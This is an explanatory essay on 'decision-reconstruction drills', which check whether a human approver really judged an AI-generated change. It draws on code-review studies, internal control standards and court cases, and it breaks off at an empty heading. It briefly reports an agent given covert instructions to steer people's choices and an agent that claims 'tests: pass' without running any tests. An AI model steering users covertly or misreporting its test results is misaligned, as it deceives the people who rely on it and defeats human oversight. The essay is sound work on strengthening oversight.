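# Decision-Reconstruction Drills: Testing Whether a Person Judged an AI-Generated Change Before Approving It

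## What an approval records and what a reconstruction drill asks

A decision-reconstruction drill is a planned exercise in which an organisation takes one past approval of an AI-generated change and tests who formed which view of that change, and on what evidence. An AI-generated change is one that an AI system produced to code, a rule, a document or the outcome of a case. Organisations that let AI systems write such changes commonly require a person, the approver, to accept them before they take effect. Their software stores the acceptance as an account name, a time and a status, which together form the recorded approval. This record shows that a person or a program accepted the change through that account, but it seldom shows whether a person had formed an opinion of the change by then.

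The term "decision-reconstruction drill" is not established in auditing or software engineering. The most similar published exercise is the "proof drill", which Bouzoukas (2026) proposed in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* to test whether an organisation can document one recent AI-influenced case. Much of the rest of the method comes from law, auditing and psychology.

### How a change takes effect

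The path is most explicit in software teams. A developer, or a coding agent (an AI program that writes code and runs commands over many steps for a developer), gathers edits into a pull request, which is a request to merge them into the shared code. Automated checks then run, including tests and, increasingly, review bots, which are AI programs that read the edits and post comments. A human reviewer looks at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and then comments, asks for revisions or approves. A person or a program then merges the request, and the merged code goes into the live system.

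The stored history of these steps can mix automated reviews with human ones. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how long pull requests at one mid-sized software company waited for their first human review. Automated accounts had produced about 38% of the review entries, and a bot may respond within seconds, so the researchers had to exclude the bot entries before they could date the first human review.

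Business rules, case files and credit decisions go through a similar process, though the tooling is less visible. In recruitment, which James Alan Miller discusses in TechTarget, software may interview a candidate, summarise the transcript and score the answers before a recruiter moves the candidate forward. The recruiter still takes the last step, but may rely on the summary alone.

A change can be altered between approval and execution, for instance when an agent adds another edit after the reviewer has accepted the previous version. GovInsider's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* says "human review" can mean that reviewers can see what matters, that they have a proper way to verify it, or that what eventually goes into use is what they approved. An organisation can ensure any one of these without ensuring the others.

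"Approval" can also mean giving a coding agent permission, while it is still working, to run a command or read a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and compared how the same people handled both kinds of approval. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often let some kind of agent action through without looking at it closely. Careful review of the finished change is therefore poor evidence of care over permissions, and the reverse is presumably true as well. The drill covers only acceptance of the change, so permissions granted along the way would need a separate inquiry.

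### An invented example

The running example is invented. A payments firm has a rule that holds suspicious card payments. An AI agent rewrites the rule, changing 900 lines. A manager has the change open for 50 seconds and then approves it, and the new rule takes effect.

A 900-line change is large by the standards of the company that He and colleagues studied. The median AI-authored pull request there changed 66 lines in the later part of the period, and requests of 500 lines or more made up about 14% of the average developer's output in April 2026. To read 900 lines in 50 seconds, the manager would have had to take in 18 lines a second, which is too fast for anyone to understand them. But 50 seconds is only how long one screen was open. The manager may have gone through the change on another machine the evening before, or spent an hour with the fraud team while they ran the new rule against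 last month's payments. Or the manager may have seen a row of green ticks and pressed the button. The short time makes this last explanation more likely, but nobody can tell from the approval entry alone which one is true.

### Four questions in one entry

Anyone who reads "approved by" followed by a manager's name will tend to take it as the answer to several questions at once. There are four, and they need separate answers:

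1. Who wrote the change?
2. Who judged it?
3. Who was entitled to accept it?
4. Whose account pressed the button?

Authorship is not clear-cut even in the example. The agent wrote the rule, but somebody instructed the agent, and somebody may have rewritten part of the result by hand. Records of authorship can also be unreliable. He et al. identified AI-authored requests by a label that the company attached through a process the researchers could not observe. They also had logs of who used the company's two main AI coding tools. Of 113 developers whose logs showed no AI use, 36 had put their names to at least one request with the AI label, so the two records disagreed for about a third of the group.

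Here, judging a change means forming a substantive judgement, which is a person's view of the change's merits, based on relevant material, that could have led to refusal. The person who did this need not be the approver. A fraud analyst may have tested the new rule and told the manager that it was fine. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 21% relied on another developer when reviewing agent-written code and 12% relied on another AI tool. It may also be that nobody judged the change because each participant assumed somebody else would.

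Entitlement depends on role and policy, and a person can have it without having judged the change, or the reverse. An analyst may understand the rule thoroughly but have no authority to accept it, while the manager who has that authority may not have looked at the rule.

The entry gives direct evidence on only the last of the four matters, the account, and even there it identifies a login, not necessarily the person who used it. Colleagues share logins, and scripts run under a person's credentials. Late in the period that He and colleagues covered, the company began to send some requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no human reviewer. To tell automated accounts from people, the researchers looked at patterns in usernames and email addresses together with signs of machine behaviour, such as templated text. They settled borderline cases by hand, including some where a person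 had called up a review bot by mentioning it in a comment.

In the example, the agent may have written the rule, an analyst may have judged it, and the head of fraud may have had the right to accept it, while the approval came from the manager's account. Or the manager may have judged the rule, had the right to accept it, and submitted the approval. The stored entry would be the same in either case.

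Others have described this gap in terms of records. Miller, in TechTarget, separates an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail covers what happened, when, through which user or system, and whether someone approved it. A decision trail must also include the evidence that was available, what the AI system summarised or recommended, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer accepted, edited or rejected, and who owned the final decision. On a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later the hospital can prove the override, but Phiri asks whether it can still establish what was on the clinician's screen or which version of the model produced the recommendation.

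In a reply to Phiri, Royce Priem adds that some of these facts, including what the person saw and whether intervention was still possible, exist only at the moment of the decision, so a later inquiry can't recover them unless they were recorded then. These posts are by individuals on a public forum and carry no official weight, but the argument doesn't depend on official backing. It explains why a contemporaneous record, made at the time of the decision and before anyone asked about it, is so valuable.

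### Why approvals have become harder to read

An approval is most reliable as evidence that a reviewer judged a change when the reviewer had time to read it. Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much time reviewers still have for reading.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company studied by He and colleagues told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests each active developer authored per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 because the number of developers also increased. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each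 reviewer roughly doubled.

The company made up the difference mostly by using software to review requests. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment, which the researchers call silent approvals, held steady at about half. Dividing the share with comments by the share that received human review shows that reviewers commented on about 44% of the requests they handled at the start and about 31% at the end. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month throughout, and almost all the extra work went into silent approvals.

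A silent approval does not show that the reviewer failed to judge the change. They may have read 40 lines with care and had nothing to add. The study offers some evidence that AI-written changes got more attention than others. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The study covers a single company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on tool budgets. It establishes that a recorded approval there came to carry less information, because a larger share of human reviews left no trace beyond the approval itself and the researchers could not tell in which of those someone had read the change.

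In the other study, Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026. Of the 202 people who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Half agreed that they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it because a rewrite would take too much time, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer regarded as their own. More than half found large changes, or changes across many files, difficult to review, and about as many had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The manager's 900-line change would be hard to review for both reasons.

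These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and strict screening cut 583 submissions to 203, so the percentages should not be generalized to all developers. The admission about approving code without full understanding is still hard to dismiss, since people have more reason to hide such a habit than to invent it. When a request contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% of respondents said they looked harder at whether it was needlessly large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it in roughly the same way as any other. Reviewers who look harder and reviewers who approve without full understanding leave the same record, the word "approved". Records of what the agents did will often be missing too, since only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions.

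### What the drill asks

A drill starts from one such approval. The people who run it assemble an evidence packet, the bounded set of records for that case. They question the approver, and they may have a competent person repeat the review independently and compare the results. For the payments firm, they would ask whether the manager, before pressing the button, had a view of what the new rule would do (for example, which payments it would now let through), what that view was based on, and whether it could have led to a refusal. The finding can be "yes", "no", "somebody else judged it", or "the evidence does not settle the matter".

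An organisation may also want to know why the AI agent wrote the rule as it did, which is easy to confuse with whether the manager judged the change before approving it. There are methods for explaining the output of AI models, and such an explanation would cover how the agent produced the 900 lines. But the manager could have approved the change without opening even a perfect explanation attached to it. The explanation matters to a drill as material that the approver did or did not use.

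The other question is whether the decision was right. The new rule may stop more fraud than the old one even if nobody judged it, and a rule that three people examined for a week may still fail, so outcomes are a weak guide to judgement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of requests with a human comment fell by almost half, while the share that reversed an earlier request declined slightly. The researchers acknowledge that reversals are a coarse measure and miss many defects, but a board that looked only at reversals would not have seen that review had changed. Correctness matters in a drill only when an error was so plain that anyone who had studied the change would have objected, because the error is then evidence about how closely the approver read the change.

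### Design, operation and the three lines

Auditors call a step that an organisation puts in place to prevent or catch errors a "control", and the manager's approval is one. They assess a control's design separately from its operation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, explains the difference in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). According to GAO, a control is well designed if it can address the risk, alone or together with other controls. It must then exist in practice. Its operating effectiveness depends on whether it was applied at the relevant times and as designed, how consistently it was applied, and "by whom or by what means".

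Suppose the payments firm requires a manager to approve every change to the rule. If the approval screen offers only a short summary written by the agent, and no way to try the rule on past payments, the design is poor and even a conscientious manager would fail. If the screen offers everything a reviewer could want but the manager opens none of it, the design may be sound, but the operation has failed. A drill mainly tests operation, but it can also expose a design fault when the packet shows that nobody in the manager's position could have formed a view.

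Under the GAO text, a control also fails in operation if the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority or competence, so even an attentive approval by such a person is a failure. The text also requires a separate assessment of each control if an organisation used substantially different controls at different times. If a company switches to automatic approval partway through a year, approvals from January and December may come from different controls, even if the history displays both as "approved".

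The Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk within an organisation, can be used to decide who should run a drill. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is part of the *Statements of Position*, the official pronouncements of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line consists of operating teams and their managers, who own the risks and run the controls. The second line consists of risk, compliance and similar specialists, who support the operating teams with expertise, monitor them and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance to the governing body, usually a board. In the example, the manager is in the first line and a fraud-risk or compliance team is in the second. Either that team or internal audit could run the drill.

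The boundaries between the lines are less firm than their numbering suggests. The risk-management commentator Norman Marks objects to the new wording (Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*) because so many functions "provide specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" that it is no longer clear who belongs in the second line. He notes that information security runs its own controls and also advises others on theirs. A fraud team at a payments firm could easily be in the same position, writing parts of a rule and later challenging changes to it. Under the model, as Mims (2026) summarises it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, second-line functions should keep enough organisational separation from the first line to notice patterns and emerging risks. A drill needs a more specific separation than this. Whoever runs it should have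 had no part in the approval under examination, and if they designed the approval step, someone else should assess the design.

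## What makes a judgement the approver's own

Anyone looking for evidence that the manager judged the new fraud rule must first define what counts as judging it. A substantive judgement requires five conditions: authority to refuse, access to the change itself, competence and time, a view with content, and sensitivity, meaning the person would probably have refused a materially worse proposal. These conditions define only what a drill is meant to detect, and courts and regulators have their own tests.

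Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are meant to establish when a person can reduce risk. A drill tests only whether someone formed a view on one past occasion, so it can do without the requirement about intentions. An approver who studied an AI-generated rule closely and then accepted it to help a friend launder money misused the approval but still judged the rule.

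### Authority to refuse

Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or acting in a workplace where others ignore whatever the person does. An unattractive option is still real, so the manager could have refused the rule even if refusing would have delayed a launch and annoyed a director.

A person can judge a change without having the authority to stop it. Suppose the manager spends a week on the rule, concludes that it is sound and accepts it, unaware that the director had arranged for it to take effect regardless. A refusal would have changed nothing, yet it would be odd to say that the manager had not judged the rule. Judging a change therefore requires only that the person could have refused it, or objected to someone who could. Whether a refusal takes effect depends on how the firm designed its control, so if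 a drill shows that the manager was powerless, this should be reported as a design fault. The weaker condition also covers the fraud analyst, who has no right to accept changes but whose objection would have reached the manager.

Powerlessness can still affect judgement indirectly. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are reported feelings, not measured knowledge, but they give some reason to suspect that people who think refusal is pointless look less closely at what they accept.

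### Access to the change itself

Ng and Ng, in a column for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, compare the reviewer of AI work to a chef who must approve a finished dish and can taste it but cannot tell what somebody substituted in the kitchen. Ng and Ng want reviewers to examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough "to make the judgment their own". Rochia (2026), in *Don’t Trust. Verify*, similarly distinguishes review, which is checking whether an output looks acceptable, from verification, which is examining the inputs, the assumptions and the alternatives. Both are opinion pieces, and Rochia runs a company, but Rochia gives a plausible reason why looking at the output is a weak check. AI systems write fluently, so a reviewer in a hurry ends up assessing whether the answer reads well and fits what they already believe.

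Rochia's verification is too much to ask of every approver, though. It would include understanding the limits a vendor has placed on its model's output, which Rochia concedes vendors rarely document in a usable way. If judgement depended on that, hardly anyone would ever have judged an AI-generated change. These limits are also not always the right thing to examine. In Rochia's own example, an organisation has to defend an AI-written summary of a regulation weeks later. A reviewer who had checked the summary against the regulation could defend the interpretation while knowing nothing about the model. The manager at the payments firm could likewise check the new rule by running it on past payments.

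The approver therefore needs some way to examine the change or its effects that does not depend entirely on the AI system that proposed it. A summary from that system is not enough, because whatever selects the facts can also steer the conclusion. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgement. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. That figure alone doesn't show how many of them would have chosen the same option unaided, so it cannot measure the steering, but it is reason enough not to treat a person's final choice as proof of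 an independent view.

A judgement can be the approver's own without being independent of every instrument, since arguably nobody has unmediated access to anything complicated. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether a person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI system's flags could have. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and risk zones could not, yet it is hard to deny that the surgeon is exercising judgement. Dependence becomes a problem when one system both proposes the change and provides the only view of it, because the approver then cannot discover that the view is wrong. Baum and Laux say that effective oversight needs an ability to assess the system that is at least partly independent of it.

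The order in which people see information also matters. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises research by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance by making people decide before they saw the AI system's recommendation, although people preferred designs without this requirement. Deciding first is good evidence of an independent view, but it isn't necessary, because a reviewer can see the recommendation and then try to prove it wrong.

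### Competence and time

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. A competent person is more likely to know what is happening and to act on it, so competence matters through its effect on the other conditions. They treat time the same way. Pressing the stop button within milliseconds of seeing that a factory robot is about to injure a worker counts for them as a real decision.

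An approver needs only enough competence to notice, with whatever tools and colleagues they have, that a change is materially worse. A new manager with no knowledge of fraud might spend a whole day on the fraud rule and reach an honest view of it. That view would be the manager's own, but it could not protect anybody if the manager couldn't tell a dangerous rule from a safe one.

The time needed to judge a change depends on what there is to notice. Fifty seconds is enough for a single changed number in a rule the manager knows well. For the 900-line rule, whoever runs the drill needs to know how long the manager spent on it in total before accepting it.

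### When nobody has the capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a paper from January, combine access, time and attention into a single notion of capacity and set it against authority. Their main definitions are these:

- **Authority**: an entity has authority over a decision if it holds the formal right to trigger it, the decision has an irreversible or externally binding effect, and the organisation recognises the entity as the decision-maker, whatever it understands.
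- **Capacity**: an entity has capacity for a decision if, in the time available, it can reconstruct a justified model of it, including its inputs, transformations and plausible failures, well enough to warrant responsibility.
- **Responsibility vacuum**: the decision took place, and no entity had both authority over it and capacity for it.
- **Ritual review**: a reviewer accepts or rejects, but the action has come apart from the reviewer's understanding.

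In their notation, for a decision D and any entity E:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

They then argue that a vacuum is unavoidable at scale wherever each decision needs its own human approval. G is the rate at which decisions arrive, and H is the rate at which a person can properly verify them. AI agents can raise G almost without limit by working in parallel, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of people. Once G exceeds some multiple τ of H, the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and review abruptly becomes a ritual.

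Suppose the manager needs 45 minutes to understand a rule change and has six hours a day, so H is eight changes a day. If 24 changes arrive and the manager divides the day equally, each gets 15 minutes and the manager understands none of them. But the manager could instead spend 45 minutes on each of eight changes and only glance at the other sixteen. All review collapses abruptly only if reviewers spread their attention evenly, which Romanchuk and Bondar assume without defending. The finding by He and colleagues that the median reviewer commented in about as many reviews a month as before fits uneven attention at least as well. An overloaded reviewer may therefore still have judged a particular change carefully.

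The argument is conceptual and comes with no data. The code examples are schematic, and the two authors say that their claim needs neither empirical validation nor a measured value of τ. That is fair for the claim that some rate of work would overwhelm any fixed group of reviewers. But it would take data to show whether a particular company has reached that rate. It would also take data to support their further claim that extra automated checks make things worse because busy reviewers turn to whichever signal is easiest to read. Checks might instead save reviewers from hunting for trivial errors and leave them more time to consider the merits of a change.

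The definitions also leave a gap that matters for a drill. A manager with full authority and ample capacity may approve a change without looking at it. There is no responsibility vacuum in that case, because one person had both the authority and the capacity, but the review was still a ritual. Showing that the manager had the time and the material therefore doesn't show that they judged the change.

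Romanchuk and Bondar's standard for verification is too strict in another way. They do not count verification as meaningful if a reviewer sees that the automated checks passed but does not engage with primary material such as the code or records of how it ran. But experts often rely on tests and colleagues. A surgeon operates based on a pathologist's report without looking through the microscope, and an engineer approves a bridge without testing the steel. We still call these judgements because the surgeon and the engineer know what the test measures, have reason to trust whoever ran it, and decide for themselves the questions it leaves open.

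The manager can rely on checks in the same way. If the manager knows that the checks replay last month's payments and that the fraud team wrote them, and then considers whether the extra payments let through are an acceptable risk, the checks are part of the judgement. A manager who knows only that the checks passed has no such basis. Romanchuk and Bondar have good reason to distrust a pass, since it shows that the existing tests succeeded but not that they are sufficient or that the change does what anyone intended. In one of their examples, a program treats an agent's work as tested if the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass", which the agent may have written without running any tests.

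Informed reliance also allows several people to share the work. If the analyst understood the rule and the manager had the right to accept it, a strict reading of the definition would count this as a vacuum, because neither person had both the understanding and the right. That seems wrong if the manager asked the analyst what the tests had shown and would have refused on a bad answer. A better requirement is that somebody examined the merits and that the approver knew enough about the examination to have a reason to rely on it.

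### A view with content

A manager who thought only "this looks fine" hardly had a view of the rule. To make the judgement their own, the manager needs some belief about what the change does and why that is acceptable. For instance, they might believe that the rule will stop holding payments under 50 dollars from long-standing customers, and that fraud losses on those payments are small. A manager with no idea of what the rule does has no belief that a worse rule could contradict.

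*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes a related requirement from the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if one can trace what it does to "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) connects this with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's "ownership condition", which requires agents to understand and accept the mechanism behind their moral decisions.

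An approver can understand a change without endorsing it. Suppose the manager understood the rule, thought it reckless and accepted it because the director insisted. The manager judged the change, but the approval does not express that judgement. Recording the drill's result as "no judgement" would hide the more alarming fact that the manager saw the problem and approved the change anyway.

The condition should not require that the person could have put the content into words at the time, because skilled people often can't say what they know. An experienced analyst, for example, may sense that a rule is wrong long before finding the reason. This allowance is more convincing for refusals than for acceptances. Noticing one danger can justify stopping a robot, but accepting 900 lines on instinct requires having somehow recognized that none of them is dangerous.

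### Sensitivity to a worse proposal

The remaining condition is that the manager's acceptance of the rule was sensitive: the manager would probably have refused a materially worse version had it arrived in the same circumstances. The version must be worse in some respect that it was the manager's job to consider. This condition adapts the notion of "tracking" that Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which comes from the literature on meaningful human control. A system tracks a reason if and only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The paper applies tracking to AI systems that ought to respond to human reasons, but it also fits an approver.

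The most serious objection to making this condition necessary is that careful reviewers miss things. If half of all fraud specialists would overlook a certain flaw, a manager who would also have overlooked it may still have judged the rule. The words "materially" and "probably" allow for such cases but make the condition somewhat vague. Sterz and colleagues accept similar vagueness in their definition because different settings call for different levels of knowledge and power. An organisation that runs drills has to be more definite and decide beforehand which faults an approver in that role should catch. With that qualification, the condition is necessary, because someone who would have accepted even a rule that released every payment from a new account was not assessing the rule.

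Sensitivity isn't enough. A program that blocks any change with a failed test is sensitive to some bad changes, and so is a manager who accepts whatever the program lets through. The manager has to refuse a bad change because of their own view of its merits, including their view of how far to trust the tests. Since R′ never arrived, no record can show directly what the manager would have done with it. A drill can only provide an estimate, based on what the manager looked at, knew and did.

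### Agreement and good outcomes

Suppose that 95 of every 100 changes from the agent are sound. A reviewer who checks each one independently and never makes a mistake accepts only those 95. A careless approver accepts all 100 and is right 95 times. The independent reviewer meets every condition above, while the careless approver fails the requirements of content and sensitivity. Yet both leave the same entry and the same good result for every sound change, so their records differ only on the five bad ones.

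Neither agreement with the AI system nor a good outcome therefore shows whether the approver exercised judgement. Measures of human contribution that count how often people alter or reject AI output face the same difficulty. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches an automated process and deliberately lets it run. The supervisor does not change that output, but would have prevented a defective one. By contrast, when a process cannot continue without an approver's sign-off, Baum and Laux call this a "gate". A person who approves everything unread is as much a gate as one who studies every line, so the fact that the rule needed the manager's approval does not show whether the manager judged it.

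### Judging something other than the change

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, however carefully, will respond only to faults that the agent discloses. If the rule released all payments from new accounts, this reviewer would refuse the change if the summary said so and accept it if the summary left that out. The reviewer judged the summary, so the right finding is that they did not judge the change, unless they had another way to learn what it did or good independent grounds for trusting this kind of summary.

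A person who judged the design but not the code has judged part of the change. Suppose the manager agreed with the fraud team that the firm should stop holding payments under 50 dollars, but the agent wrote 500 in the code. The manager would have refused a bad policy but had no means of catching the coding error, so a plain "yes" or "no" would misdescribe whether the manager judged the change. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades the review of a text from acceptance without review, through automated review only, partial human review and full human review, up to structured validation such as independent checking by several people. The result of a drill can likewise record partial review and specify which part the person judged. Whether that was enough depends on what the firm meant the approval to cover. If the manager knew that another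 competent person had examined the code, judging the design may have been all that the role required.

It is harder to say whether the judgement is the approver's own when a manager set a rule for approvals, "accept if all checks pass", and never saw the change. Baum and colleagues defend control of this general kind. They argue that when an AI agent takes many small actions, a person should set the terms in advance: what the agent is to pursue, what it may do, which considerations count and when it must hand a case back. They also require the person to inspect the results afterwards and revise the terms. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students seeking supervision, which the leader would never have wanted. A person can notice and correct this pattern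 only by looking at the refusals together.

That is a real exercise of judgement, but it is about a class of changes. Baum and Laux draw a similar distinction between asking whether a decision was acceptable and asking whether the space of permissible decisions is adequately constrained. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper on autonomous weapons, accepts that people need not decide at every step, but argues that their judgement can become so remote from the outcome that it no longer serves purposes such as safety and the attribution of responsibility. For the manager, the accurate finding is that nobody judged this change, though somebody may have judged the policy that admitted it. The drill can then examine the policy by asking whether the manager knew what the checks covered and ever reviewed what they had let through. Romanchuk and Bondar list ownership of whole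 batches or systems among the ways out of a responsibility vacuum, and such a manager might qualify as an owner. An entry that names the manager as approver of each change would still mislead its readers.

### Judgement passed between people and programs

A manager who studied the rule, decided to accept it and told an agent to submit the approval has judged the change, even if the approval was submitted from the agent's account. It matters, though, that the agent submitted the version the manager had studied, and that the manager had actually decided. A manager who said "Submit it if you think it's ready" would have left the decision to the agent.

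A committee's approval can look better supported than it is. Suppose three members accept the fraud rule together. The engineer examined the code and relied on the fraud lead for the policy, the fraud lead did the reverse, and the chair asked both what they had found. This is a sensible division of labour because someone examined each part, but it may still leave gaps, for example if neither checked that the code carried out the policy. If the engineer and the fraud lead each sincerely assumed that the other had run the rule on past payments, the minutes would record three approvals even though nobody had run that test.

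Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same thing but, for simplicity, set aside the responsibility of a group as such. A drill can trace each act of reliance back until it reaches a person who examined the matter, without settling whether a committee can make judgements of its own. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a chain that never reaches such a person. The reviewer points to the automated checks, the checks rest on the agent's report that it has finished, and the program coordinating the agent has confirmed only that the report arrived in the right form.

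## How courts and regulators tell a decision from a signature

Long before AI systems wrote changes for people to approve, courts were asking whether officials had really decided the orders they signed. The question usually comes up when someone who lost wants the order set aside. Regulators of automated decisions face it because a company can escape some of their rules by showing that a person made the decision. Their tests and the courts' overlap with the conditions for a substantive judgement, but differ on who has to prove what.

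### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

The leading American cases come from one dispute over the fees that market agencies charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. A federal statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates, but only after a "full hearing". In June 1933 the Secretary signed an order that cut the rates and cited "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out the allegation without requiring the government to answer it.

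In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the officer who makes the findings must consider and appraise the evidence behind them. In the opinion's best-known sentence, "The one who decides must hear." Hearing included reading, since the parties could argue in writing, and assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence. But the statute did not allow one official to examine the evidence and another, who had considered none of it, to make the findings. The agencies challenging the order claimed that this had happened. They said an Acting Secretary had listened to the oral argument but taken no responsibility for the order, and the Secretary had signed it without having listened. The Court refused to treat the recital in the order as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion", and it sent the case back so that the agencies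 could try to prove their claim.

The ruling concerned a proceeding that resembled a trial, which the court distinguished from ordinary executive action. A manager's approval of a fraud rule is closer to ordinary executive action, so the case is a useful comparison for a drill but does not bind the firm.

The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time to get its drift. The record had about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He had taken home and read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument, and had met several times with officials. The staff who had presented the government's case drafted 180 findings, which he signed with a few changes to the rates. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said that it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men in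 the Bureau".

In 1938 the US Supreme Court held the order invalid because the agencies did not see its 180 findings until it arrived, and so had no chance to answer them. The justices assumed that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough from the briefs and his staff, and said that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required. Five weeks later, when they refused to rehear the case, they gave a different explanation, that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, so the 1938 ruling is a poor guide to how much an official has to read.

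The dispute returned to court over the Secretary's new order on who should receive more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. This time the trial court let the agencies question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Their lawyers emphasised a memorandum he had disregarded, in which an official raised points in the agencies' favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". They reasoned that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials with similar duties deserve the same respect.

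Justice Roberts dissented on a different point. It was plain to him that the Secretary had not considered how conditions at the stockyards had changed since 1933. The new order kept the old rates exactly, and Roberts noted that the examiner's report had also left every cost finding but one untouched, "even to the fourth decimal place". The majority thought the Secretary had noticed the changes and given them less weight than the agencies wanted. The same difficulty arises in a drill when an approver's note repeats the AI agent's wording. Repetition is some evidence that the approver did not think about the agent's change, but a person who thought about it and agreed might also repeat the wording.

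The 1941 ruling rests on the presumption of regularity, under which American courts presume that officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court set out exceptions to the protection against questioning in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). If an official made formal findings at the time, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning the official about them. If there are no such findings, questioning may be the only way to learn how the official decided. An approval entry with a name and a time but no reasons resembles a decision without formal findings.

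### Eleven minutes for a visa

Australian courts have been more willing to infer from the circumstances that an official did not consider a case. They ask whether the official gave "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" to the merits, which involves an "active intellectual process". The Federal Court of Australia applied this test in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), where the immigration minister had cancelled two people's visas on national-interest grounds. *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* (Donnelly, 2018) records that all three judges found the minister had failed the test.

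A later case depended on how long a minister had spent considering a decision. Frederick Chetcuti had come to Australia from Malta in 1948, aged two, and was nearing the end of a 24-year sentence for murdering his wife. On 14 August 2017, with both sides' consent, a court quashed a decision to cancel his visa. The minister cancelled it again later that day. Chetcuti argued that the minister could not have considered the matter properly. In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), the first judge, in the Federal Court of Australia, placed the burden of proof on Chetcuti and was not persuaded.

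Chetcuti won on appeal by two votes to one. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that the court set the cancellation aside because the minister appeared to have spent just 11 minutes on it, with a 130-page brief in front of him, or about five seconds a page. The issues in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) included whether Chetcuti had proved the 11-minute figure on the balance of probabilities, and whether the first judge should have drawn an inference under *Jones v Dunkel*. That rule lets a court infer that evidence a party could have given, but did not, would not have helped that party.

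On the day of the appeal judgment, a new minister cancelled the visa again. According to a later judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, the written record of that decision gave 1.00 pm on the previous day as the time the minister began considering the department's submission. A recorded start time is useful, but it cannot show what the minister thought about afterwards.

Also, no fixed number of minutes makes a decision safe or unsafe. In another visa case before the Federal Court of Australia, the minister had spent about an hour on the decision, and the applicant cited several errors in the minister's reasons as a sign of inattention. The court found no failure to consider the matter and dismissed the challenge. How far a short review time can support a finding about one approver depends on what the system's records measured.

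### A letter without a decision

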